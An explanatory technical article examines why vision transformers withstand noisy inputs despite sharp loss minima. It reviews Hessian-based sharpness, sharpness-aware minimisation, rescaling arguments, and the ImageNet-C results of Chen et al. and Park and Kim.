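# Why transformers withstand noisy inputs although they train on sharp loss landscapes

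## Sharpness in the weights and noise in the inputs

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of pieces, such as word fragments or square patches of an image, and computes each new representation of a piece from all the others. The design was introduced for language processing in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and vision transformers (ViTs) apply it to images. Transformers often keep much of their accuracy when noise degrades the input, and in several comparisons they keep more of it than convolutional networks, the older standard for images, which scan a picture with small filters. This seems to conflict with a second finding, that training tends to leave transformers at *sharp minima*, where small changes to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) greatly increase the error on the training data. Chen and colleagues reported sharp minima for vision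 transformers in 2022, according to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023).

Since the 1990s, researchers have expected a network at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the error, to perform better on new data than one at a sharp minimum. On that view, a noise-tolerant network at a sharp minimum looks like a contradiction.

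Robustness to noisy inputs and a sharp loss landscape seem contradictory only if we treat the experiments that measure them as the same. Let $f(w, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$. To test robustness to noise, we hold $w$ fixed and compare $f(w, x)$ with $f(w, x + \Delta x)$. To measure sharpness, we hold the data fixed and change $w$. A network could in principle be robust to one kind of change and sensitive to the other, and how closely the two are related depends on the model.

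### The curvature of the loss

Training lowers the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(w, x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the output for $x_i$ lies from the correct answer $y_i$. With the data fixed, $L$ depends on the weights alone, and its graph is the *loss landscape*: a surface with one horizontal dimension for each weight, often many millions of them.

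For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a second-order expansion gives

$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + \delta^\top \nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $H$, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian determines how fast the loss rises around it. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is the total curvature over all directions.

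These two numbers correspond to two ways of disturbing the weights. *Average-case sharpness* is the expected rise in loss when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$. *Worst-case sharpness* is the rise under the most harmful change of length at most $\rho$. For small $\rho$, at a minimum,

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H), \qquad S_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H).$$

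Which of two minima is sharper can depend on whether sharpness is measured in the worst case or on average. If one Hessian has a single eigenvalue of 100 and zeros elsewhere, and another has a thousand eigenvalues of 1, the first minimum is a hundred times sharper in the worst case, but the second is ten times sharper on average. The perturbation sizes can also differ, because Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\rho$ on $p$ weights has a typical length of $\rho\sqrt{p}$, which is far more than $\rho$ in a large network.

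Andriushchenko and colleagues derive more general versions of both approximations. They warn that if training stops before it reaches a minimum, the gradient term dominates at small radii, so the worst-case rise is roughly $\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|_2$ and measures slope instead of curvature. They also compute sharpness on small batches of $m$ training examples and average over the batches, a variant known as $m$-sharpness.

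### Why researchers expected flat minima to generalise

The flat-minimum hypothesis goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), more than twenty years before the transformer, and they developed it at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant, and they preferred such minima because their weights can be described in fewer bits. Each weight at a sharp minimum must be specified to many digits, because a rounding error would spoil the fit, while a few digits are enough at a flat one. If each weight $w_i$ can move by $\Delta w_i$ without changing the outputs much, describing the weights takes $-\sum_i \log \Delta w_i$ bits, up to a constant. A network with a shorter description is simpler, and by the minimum description length principle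 a simpler network that fits the data should overfit less.

The training method flat minimum search lowered the bit count along with the error. In one small test, networks had to decide whether a point lay to the right or left of zero. They learned from 200 noisy examples, on which no method could get an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with flat minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

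The idea returned to prominence because of a practical problem with batch size. Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but practitioners had noticed that they produce worse models. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained each of six fully connected and convolutional networks twice, first with batches of 256 examples and then with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well in most cases, but the small-batch version did better on test data for all six networks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points.

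They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and expressing the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. For a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, sharpness was about 9% after small-batch training and about 925% after large-batch training. Across the six networks, large-batch training gave minima from about 9 to over 200 times as sharp as small-batch training did. They proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they settle in a wide one. They also found that the loss around the sharp minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, of perhaps 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

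Parts of this account did not hold up. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) aimed at "closing the generalization gap" of large-batch training, as its subtitle puts it. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites work that attributes the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch runs and removes it by adjusting that number. Also, none of the six networks was a transformer, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later found little correlation between sharpness and test error in transformers.

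### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The hypothesis did produce a training method that works. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the loss at the current weights with the highest loss in a small ball around them:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) + \lambda \|w\|_2^2 .$$

The last term is ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights. Solving the inner maximisation exactly at every step would cost far too much, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it with a single step. To first order, the most harmful direction is the gradient itself, which gives

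$$\hat{\epsilon}(w) = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(\nabla L(w + \hat{\epsilon}(w)) + 2\lambda w\big),$$

with step size $\eta$. The method climbs a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the loss gradient there, returns to the starting point and uses that gradient for the descent. Every update therefore takes two gradient computations in place of one. A full derivation would add a term for the way $\hat{\epsilon}$ itself depends on $w$. Foret and colleagues dropped it for speed, and when they put it back in an initial experiment, performance got worse, which surprised them.

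They gave the ordinary runs twice as many passes through the data to make up for the extra cost. Even so, SAM cut the test error of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. As motivation they offered a theorem. With high probability over the choice of training set,

$$L_{\text{pop}}(w) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) + h\big(\|w\|_2^2 / \rho^2\big),$$

where $L_{\text{pop}}$ is the expected loss on new data and $h$ is an increasing function. The new data in this bound come from the same distribution as the training data. A photograph covered in sensor noise doesn't, so the theorem offers no guarantee about corrupted images.

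### When an input change is a weight change

There is one model in which noise in the input really does amount to a change in the weights. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, consider the linear model $f(w, x) = w^\top x$. Disturb the input by $\Delta x$, and define

$$\Delta w = \frac{w^\top \Delta x}{\|x\|_2^2}\, x .$$

Then $\Delta w^\top x = w^\top \Delta x$, and so

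$$f(w, x + \Delta x) = w^\top x + w^\top \Delta x = (w + \Delta w)^\top x = f(w + \Delta w, x).$$

If $w = (2, 1)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output $w \cdot x$ from 3 to 3.2. Changing the weights to $(2.1, 1.1)$ instead also gives 3.2.

The identity is exact, and it supports the old intuition that if small weight changes barely affect the output, small input changes should barely affect it either. But $\Delta w$ depends on $x$, so input noise can be treated as a weight change for only one example at a time. On a second example, $x' = (1, -1)$, the same input noise again shifts the output by 0.2, while the weight change $(0.1, 0.1)$ doesn't shift it at all. Sharpness involves a single weight change applied to the whole training set, whereas noise disturbs each input differently.

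Even in the linear model, equally sharp solutions can differ in their sensitivity to input noise. With squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w^\top x - y)^2$, the Hessian is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the training examples and does not depend on $w$. If there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and all of them have the same curvature. However, Gaussian input noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so solutions with larger weights are more sensitive.

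### The same function at two sharpnesses

The opposite case, equal sensitivity with unequal sharpness, needs only one more layer. Let $f(x) = uvx$, a network with one weight in each of two layers, and train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The loss is $L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$, and every pair with $uv = 1$ is a minimum. At such a pair the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

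with eigenvalues $0$ and $u^2 + v^2$. Compare the weights $(1, 1)$ with $(10, 0.1)$:

| | $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ | $(u, v) = (10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $f(x) = x$ | $f(x) = x$ |
| Output when noise turns the input 1 into 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.05 | about 0.0026 | about 0.125 |

No test on inputs, noisy or clean, could tell these two networks apart. By the usual measure one of them is fifty times sharper.

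The general argument comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Multiplying the input of a rectifier, the common activation function $\max(z, 0)$, by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This change of weights, called a *reparametrisation*, does change the Hessian, from $H$ to $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $1/\alpha$ for the weights of the first layer and $\alpha$ for those of the second. With $\alpha = 10$, this rule converts the left-hand column of the table into the right-hand one. For networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers, Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be reparametrised to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily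 large.

Other definitions also fail. The volume of the connected low-loss region, which is how Dinh and colleagues formalise Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea, is infinite for every minimum with non-zero layers, so it cannot rank them. The measure closest to that of Keskar and colleagues is the highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$. Shrinking the first layer until its norm equals $\epsilon$ can raise this loss, because the search region then contains a point where that layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input.

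Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp equivalents exist, but did not show whether training would reach them. In the two-weight example it can, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant. A run that starts at $(10, 0)$ therefore ends close to $(10, 0.1)$, and the sharpness of the result depends on the starting point. Rescaling also can't lower the sharpness past a minimum in that example, since $u^2 + v^2$ is at least 2 when $uv = 1$. And Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the version of Keskar's measure that searches only a random subspace. They did point out that sensitivity to inputs is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling or otherwise preprocessing the inputs changes the gradient of the output with respect to them. A statement about noise robustness therefore means little unless the units of the input and the size of the noise are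 fixed.

*Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in *ASAM* (2021), is a repair for the rescaling problem. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its own size. In the worst-case version the constraint $\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho$ becomes $\|\delta / |w|\|_2 \le \rho$, with division weight by weight; in the average-case version the noise on $w_i$ has standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$. The ball of allowed changes becomes an ellipsoid, longer along the larger weights. At a minimum and for small $\rho$,

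$$S_{\max}^{\text{adaptive}} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(H \odot |w||w|^\top\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Both columns of the table then give the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, with a largest eigenvalue of 2, and the spurious difference is gone.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a large constant pushes both the usual classification loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction. They therefore also measure sharpness after normalising the outputs to a standard spread.

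### Which noise, and how to test for it

Papers on this subject use the word "noise" for several unrelated things. *Input noise* disturbs the data that the model receives, like grain in a photograph. *Weight noise* disturbs the parameters, and average-case sharpness measures its effect. *Label noise* consists of wrong labels in the training set. Foret and colleagues found that SAM is robust to label noise, but that result does not bear directly on noisy inputs. *Gradient noise* comes from estimating the gradient on a small batch. It exists only during training, and Keskar's explanation refers to this kind of noise. Some experiments combine several kinds. In the left-or-right task of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 5% of the labels were wrong and every input carried Gaussian noise, so the result cannot be attributed to tolerance of input noise alone.

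For images, the standard tests of robustness to noise come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C takes the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, 75 in all:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
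- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C does the same for the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Models are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how they handle corruptions that were not in their training data.

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 types of corruption, it divides the sum of a model's error rates over the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and then averages the 15 ratios. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate convolutional network, scores 76.7%. Part of that improvement comes from ResNet-50's lower error on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative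 mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratios. By that measure, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything it declined. Any claim that one architecture is "more robust" than another depends on which of the two scores is used.

A good average on ImageNet-C also only partly reflects robustness to noise, because just three of its 15 corruptions are noise in the strict sense. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that the benchmark omits occlusions, translations and rotations, which are also common disturbances.

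Corruption robustness is an average over disturbances that do not depend on the model. *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy under the most harmful small change to the input, which an attacker finds by searching against the particular model. Networks can resist random noise and still fail badly under attack. The split is the same as the one between the two kinds of sharpness:

| | Averaged over changes | Most harmful change |
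|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | average-case sharpness | worst-case sharpness |
| Change to the input | corruption robustness | adversarial robustness |

The two entries in the table's right-hand column are similar enough to share software. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed worst-case sharpness by adapting Auto-PGD, an algorithm for finding adversarial inputs, and running it on the weights. The puzzle about transformers, as people usually state it, links worst-case changes to the weights (top right) with random noise in the inputs (bottom left), which differ both in what is changed and in how the change is chosen.

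### Inside a transformer block

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a *token*; a language model does the same with word fragments. Stack the $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. An attention layer multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to obtain queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

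where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. For token $i$ this means taking the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key of every token, and converting these scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(q_i^\top k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$, so the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values $v_j$. Noise in token $j$ can affect this output directly through $v_j$, scaled down by $a_{ij}$, or indirectly by changing the scores and therefore the attention weights.

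The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with more entries tend to be larger. Without this factor the softmax could saturate, putting nearly all the weight on one token, and its gradients would become extremely small. Queries and keys enter the scores only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, so doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves the function unchanged, as with $u$ and $v$ above. Attention has further symmetries of this sort, which adaptive sharpness does not remove. Real transformers run several attention computations, or heads, side by side and combine the results.

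In a typical vision transformer each attention layer alternates with a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to their input instead of replacing it. Ahead of each comes *layer normalisation*, which rescales a token vector $z$ with $D$ entries to

$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number, or adding the same number to all its entries, leaves the result practically unchanged.

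If a linear layer feeds straight into a normalisation, multiplying all of that layer's weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by $\alpha^2$. Halving the weights therefore makes the minimum four times as sharp in those directions, while every prediction stays the same on both clean and noisy inputs.

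## Vision transformers and ResNets trained from scratch on ImageNet

The claim that transformers converge to sharp minima comes mainly from one set of experiments. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (posted in June 2021 and published at the ICLR conference in 2022), Chen, Hsieh and Gong measured the loss landscapes of three image classifiers and then flattened those landscapes with SAM. They were more interested in training than in noise. At the time, vision transformers beat convolutional networks only after pre-training on huge image collections (304 million labelled images in one case) or with several strong augmentations, which are random alterations of the training images.

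### Curvature and corruption in the same models

The main comparison is between ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 60 million weights; ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million weights and patches of 16 by 16 pixels; and Mixer-B/16, with 59 million weights. The Mixer takes the same patches as the ViT, but instead of attention it uses a small ordinary network to mix information between patches, with the same weights for every image. All three were trained on ImageNet from random starting weights, with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation.

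Chen and colleagues found the largest Hessian eigenvalue by power iteration on 10% of the training images. They multiplied a random vector by the Hessian 100 times to line it up with the direction of greatest curvature. They measured average-case sharpness by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and averaging the training loss over 1,000 draws. Their ImageNet-C score is plain accuracy, averaged over five severities and 19 types of corruption instead of the usual 15. The last column below is ImageNet-C accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

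| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss | Loss under weight noise | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6 | 46.6 | 62 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4 | 33.8 | 51 |
| ResNet-152 with SAM | 42.0 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3 | 52.2 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9 | 56.5 | 71 |
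| Mixer-B/16 with SAM | 22.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4 | 48.8 | 63 |

Without SAM, the ViT's largest eigenvalue is about 4 times the ResNet's, and the Mixer's is about 9 times the ResNet's. Chen and colleagues call these gaps "orders of magnitude" in the body of the paper, which overstates their own figures. In the introduction they write "almost an order of magnitude", which fits the Mixer but somewhat overstates the ViT's gap.

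Weight noise raised the training loss by 1.5 for the ResNet, 6.0 for the ViT and 7.3 for the Mixer. The two larger increases are hard to interpret. A classifier that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. If the table's losses are cross-entropy, the noise erased nearly everything the ViT had learned, and a disturbance that large reveals little about the curvature close to the minimum.

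ViT-B/16 trained without SAM had a sharp loss landscape but was not unusually robust, so it does not show the combination that makes transformers puzzling. It classified 46.6% of the corrupted images correctly, against 50.0% for the ResNet. Some of that gap reflects the ViT's lower accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on corrupted images was also a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy, 62% against 64% for the ResNet.

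Training with SAM reversed both comparisons. The ViT's largest Hessian eigenvalue was now half the ResNet's, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was higher, at 56.5% against 52.2%. So in this experiment the transformer beat the ResNet on corrupted images only when it had reached the flatter minimum.

Among the six models in the table, the flatter model has the higher ImageNet-C accuracy in 13 of the 15 possible pairs. The model with higher clean accuracy also has the higher ImageNet-C accuracy in all 15. On this evidence, sharpness does not help predict which model handles corruption better once clean accuracy is known. The 13 pairs therefore do not show that flatness protects against corruption.

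The smaller models show the transformer's robustness more clearly. With ordinary training, ViT-S/16 was less accurate than the similarly sized ResNet-50 on clean images (74.4% against 76.0%) but more accurate on ImageNet-C (46.5% against 44.6%). These figures are the SAM scores minus the reported SAM gains. Chen and colleagues report no eigenvalue for either model, so we can't tell whether ViT-S/16 also had the sharper loss landscape.

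### What SAM changed besides the curvature

SAM does not isolate the effect of flatness. Chen and colleagues tuned the radius $\rho$ separately for each architecture, using 0.2 for ViT-B/16, 0.02 for ResNet-152 and 0.6 for the Mixer. The ViT therefore trained against weight perturbations ten times as large as the ResNet's, which may be why its eigenvalue ended up lower. SAM also increased the norm of the ViT's weights from 269 to 354 and reduced the proportion of active neurons in the first layers, strongly in the Mixer and less so in the ViT.

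Extra compute doesn't explain the gains from SAM. Training the ordinary ViT for 600 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300, to match SAM's compute, improved neither its clean accuracy nor its robustness. The benefit also doesn't depend on the Adam family of optimisers usually used to train transformers. With plain stochastic gradient descent, SAM raised the ViT's clean accuracy from 71.5% to 79.1%.

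Chen and colleagues also trained the models on adversarial images, in which an attacker may change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The ViT again did worse than the ResNet without SAM and slightly better with it. Without SAM, the ViT classified 54.3% of attacked test images correctly and the ResNet 59.2%. With SAM, the figures were 62.0% and 61.0%.

SAM improved the ViT's clean accuracy by 5.3 points with training on ImageNet alone, but by only 1.4 points after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their large gains may therefore not carry over to the heavily pre-trained transformers that do well on corruption benchmarks.

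### Attention without its softmax

An ablation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the ViT's sharpness does not come from attention, although attention is the obvious difference from a ResNet. They had noticed that the Mixer fitted the training data better than the ViT, despite having fewer weights, but did much worse on test images. They suspected that the softmax in attention keeps the ViT from overfitting as the Mixer does. So they removed the softmax from ViT-B/16, which let queries and keys interact without that restriction, and retrained the model.

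| ViT-B/16 | With softmax | Without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 74.6 | 70.5 |
| Loss under weight noise | 6.66 | 7.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 738.8 | 1,236.2 |

Without the softmax, the attention weights can have any size or sign, so the outputs are no longer averages of the values. The altered model fitted the training data more closely, but its accuracy was four points lower and it ended at a sharper minimum. So within a transformer, averaging attention is associated with a flatter landscape. The ablation doesn't compare attention with convolution, and Chen and colleagues don't report an ImageNet-C score for the altered model, so the effect of removing the softmax on noise robustness is unknown.

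The curvature of the separate components is also evidence against attention being the main source of sharpness. Chen and colleagues computed the Hessian for one group of weights at a time. In the ordinary ViT, the largest eigenvalue was 300.4 for the embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens, 281.4 for the two-layer networks and 179.8 for the attention layers. It also fell from 44.4 in the first block to 32.4 in the sixth and 26.9 in the twelfth.

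They explain the trend over depth with a known formula for plain multilayer networks. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs of the activation function in layer $k$. Then

$$\mathcal{H}_k = B_k W_{k+1}^\top \mathcal{H}_{k+1} W_{k+1} B_k + D_k ,$$

where $W_{k+1}$ holds the next layer's weights, $B_k$ the slopes of the activation function, and $D_k$ a term from its second derivative. The curvature at layer $k$ includes the curvature at layer $k+1$, multiplied by that layer's weights on both sides. It can therefore build up on the way back to the first layer. The formula leaves out attention and normalisation, so for a transformer it is only a guide.

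### How easily the largest eigenvalue moves

A fourfold difference between a ViT and a ResNet sounds large until we see how much the eigenvalue varies within a single architecture. Chen and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with different strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | ImageNet (%) | Norm of the weights | Loss under weight noise | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.2 | 339.8 | 4.22 | 507.4 |
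| 0.3 | 74.6 | 269.3 | 6.66 | 738.8 |
| 0.4 | 74.7 | 236.7 | 7.08 | 1,548.9 |
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 211.8 | 7.21 | 2,251.7 |

Accuracy stayed within half a point while the eigenvalue more than quadrupled. Changing one training setting therefore changed the ViT's curvature by about as much as the gap between the ViT and the ResNet.

Weight scale probably accounts for much of this, because smaller weights ahead of a normalisation mean higher curvature for the same predictions. If that inverse-square rule held for every weight in the network, the product $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|_2^2$ would not depend on scale. Some weights in a ViT don't follow the rule, but the product is still a useful rough correction. From the weakest to the strongest weight decay, it grows by a factor of 1.7, while the raw eigenvalue grows by a factor of 4.4. The same correction reduces the gap between the Mixer and the ViT from a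 factor of 2.2 to 1.2. The effect of SAM remains large after the correction, with the ViT's eigenvalue falling by a factor of about 20, compared with 35 for the raw value.

Strong augmentation moved the two measures of sharpness in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The largest eigenvalue, which measures sharpness in the steepest direction, rose from 738.8 to 1,659.3, while the loss under weight noise, which reflects average sharpness across directions, fell from 6.66 to 1.23.

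The augmented network had the largest top eigenvalue of the three networks, 79 times that of the SAM-trained ViT, but their clean accuracies were almost the same, at 79.6% and 79.9%. The augmented network was also the most stable when given an even blend of two images. It predicted a class that belonged to neither image in 21.4% of cases, compared with 39.6% for the SAM-trained ViT and 57.9% for the ordinary one. Its low rate is unsurprising, because Mixup trains on blends of this kind.

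### The opposite result from Park and Kim

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) concluded instead that attention flattens the loss landscape. They computed Hessian eigenvalues for ResNet-50 and ViT-Ti, a very small vision transformer, at the end of warm-up and after 100, 200 and 300 epochs. The ViT's eigenvalues were smaller in magnitude than the ResNet's during training. The ViT was also more robust to high-frequency noise.

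Park and Kim did find a drawback, which is that many of the ViT's eigenvalues were negative, while only a few of the ResNet's were. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards, as at a saddle point. Early in training, negative eigenvalues were more common when the ViT was trained on only 6% of the data, and larger datasets suppressed them. In their conference slides, Park and Kim summarise convolution as "convex but sharp" and self-attention as "flat but non-convex".

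Park and Kim argue that negative curvature obstructs training, and that this is why ViTs do badly on small datasets. The usual explanation is overfitting, which should produce low training loss and high test error. When Park and Kim reduced the training set, the ViT's training loss rose along with its test error, which looks more like a failure to optimise. However, they trained their models with strong augmentation, which makes overfitting harder. Chen and colleagues trained a Mixer without strong augmentation, and it had the lowest training loss but the worst accuracy, the pattern expected from overfitting.

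Park and Kim also tested the effect of attention more directly than by comparing a ViT with a ResNet. When they replaced some of the convolutional blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention blocks, the large eigenvalues shrank in the early phase of training. Adding attention heads to a ViT also flattened the landscape. The average positive eigenvalue fell roughly as the number of heads to the power $-0.56$, so doubling the heads cut it by about a third. Theory for very wide attention layers predicts a power of $-0.5$.

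### How both results can be right

The two groups measured different quantities on differently trained models:

| | Chen and colleagues | Park and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 and ViT-Ti |
| Optimiser | SGD for the ResNet (90 epochs), AdamW for the ViT (300 epochs) | AdamW for both (300 epochs) |
| Augmentation | crops and flips | RandAugment, random erasing, mixup, CutMix |
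| Function measured | training loss | training loss plus a penalty on the weights, on augmented images |
| Eigenvalues | the largest, over 10% of the training set | the five largest for each batch of 16 images |

Measuring sharpness on separate batches instead of the pooled data can reverse a ranking, even if nothing else differs. Suppose two networks each have two directions in weight space, and we measure their curvatures on two batches. Network A has curvatures $(10, 0)$ on one batch and $(0, 10)$ on the other, while network B has $(8, 0)$ on both. On each batch, A is sharper, with a largest eigenvalue of 10 against 8. On the pooled data, A's Hessian is the average of the two, with curvatures $(5, 5)$, so B is sharper with 8. If the steep directions of a ViT agree from image to image more than those of a ResNet, the ViT could look flatter than the ResNet on small batches and sharper on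 the pooled data, but neither paper tests this.

Park and Kim would also object to the choice of function. They warn that measuring curvature on clean images without the weight penalty gives incorrect results, because training minimises a different function. The warning is fair for augmented training, where the final weights need not minimise the clean loss. The penalty matters less, because it adds the same constant to every eigenvalue for both architectures.

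The loss function raises a further doubt about the ViT-ResNet comparison. Chen and colleagues trained their ViTs and Mixers with a sigmoid loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For their landscape plots, they switched to cross-entropy to make the comparison fair, and they note that the sigmoid landscape is even sharper. They do not specify which loss they used to compute the eigenvalues. If they used the sigmoid loss for the ViT, its eigenvalue is higher than the ResNet's partly because of the loss rather than the architecture.

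Weight scale can't fully explain the disagreement, because it persists in plots that use filter normalisation, which scales each random direction to match the size of the network's own weights. Both groups made such plots, and the ViT looks sharper than the ResNet in one paper and flatter in the other. Augmentation is a plausible reason, because a plot along random directions reflects average flatness, and Chen and colleagues found that augmentation made ViT-B/16 much flatter on average. But the models also differ in size and optimiser, and neither group varied these factors one at a time across both architectures.

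Raw curvature is a poor basis for ranking architectures. Chen and colleagues found that a base-size ViT, trained from scratch on ImageNet with AdamW and weak augmentation, ended at a sharper point than a ResNet trained with SGD. This result does not establish that transformers in general converge to sharp minima. Comparing curvature within one architecture is safer, especially when the change is as large as the one SAM produces.

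### Layer-by-layer curvature in CLIP

These measurements date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly reduce a whole network to one number or one spectrum. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, measured curvature separately in each layer of three vision transformers from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. For each layer they estimated the average curvature per weight, which is the trace of the Hessian $H$ divided by the number of weights. To estimate the trace, they averaged $v^\top H v$ over 750 vectors $v$ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, since the expected value of $v^\top H v$ is the trace of $H$.

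Within these networks, curvature differed between layers by more than a factor of ten, a wider spread than the raw eigenvalue gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152 in the ImageNet experiments. A single curvature value for the whole network may mainly describe a few sharp layers. For the same reason, SAM's single radius for all weights may be too large for some layers and too small for others.

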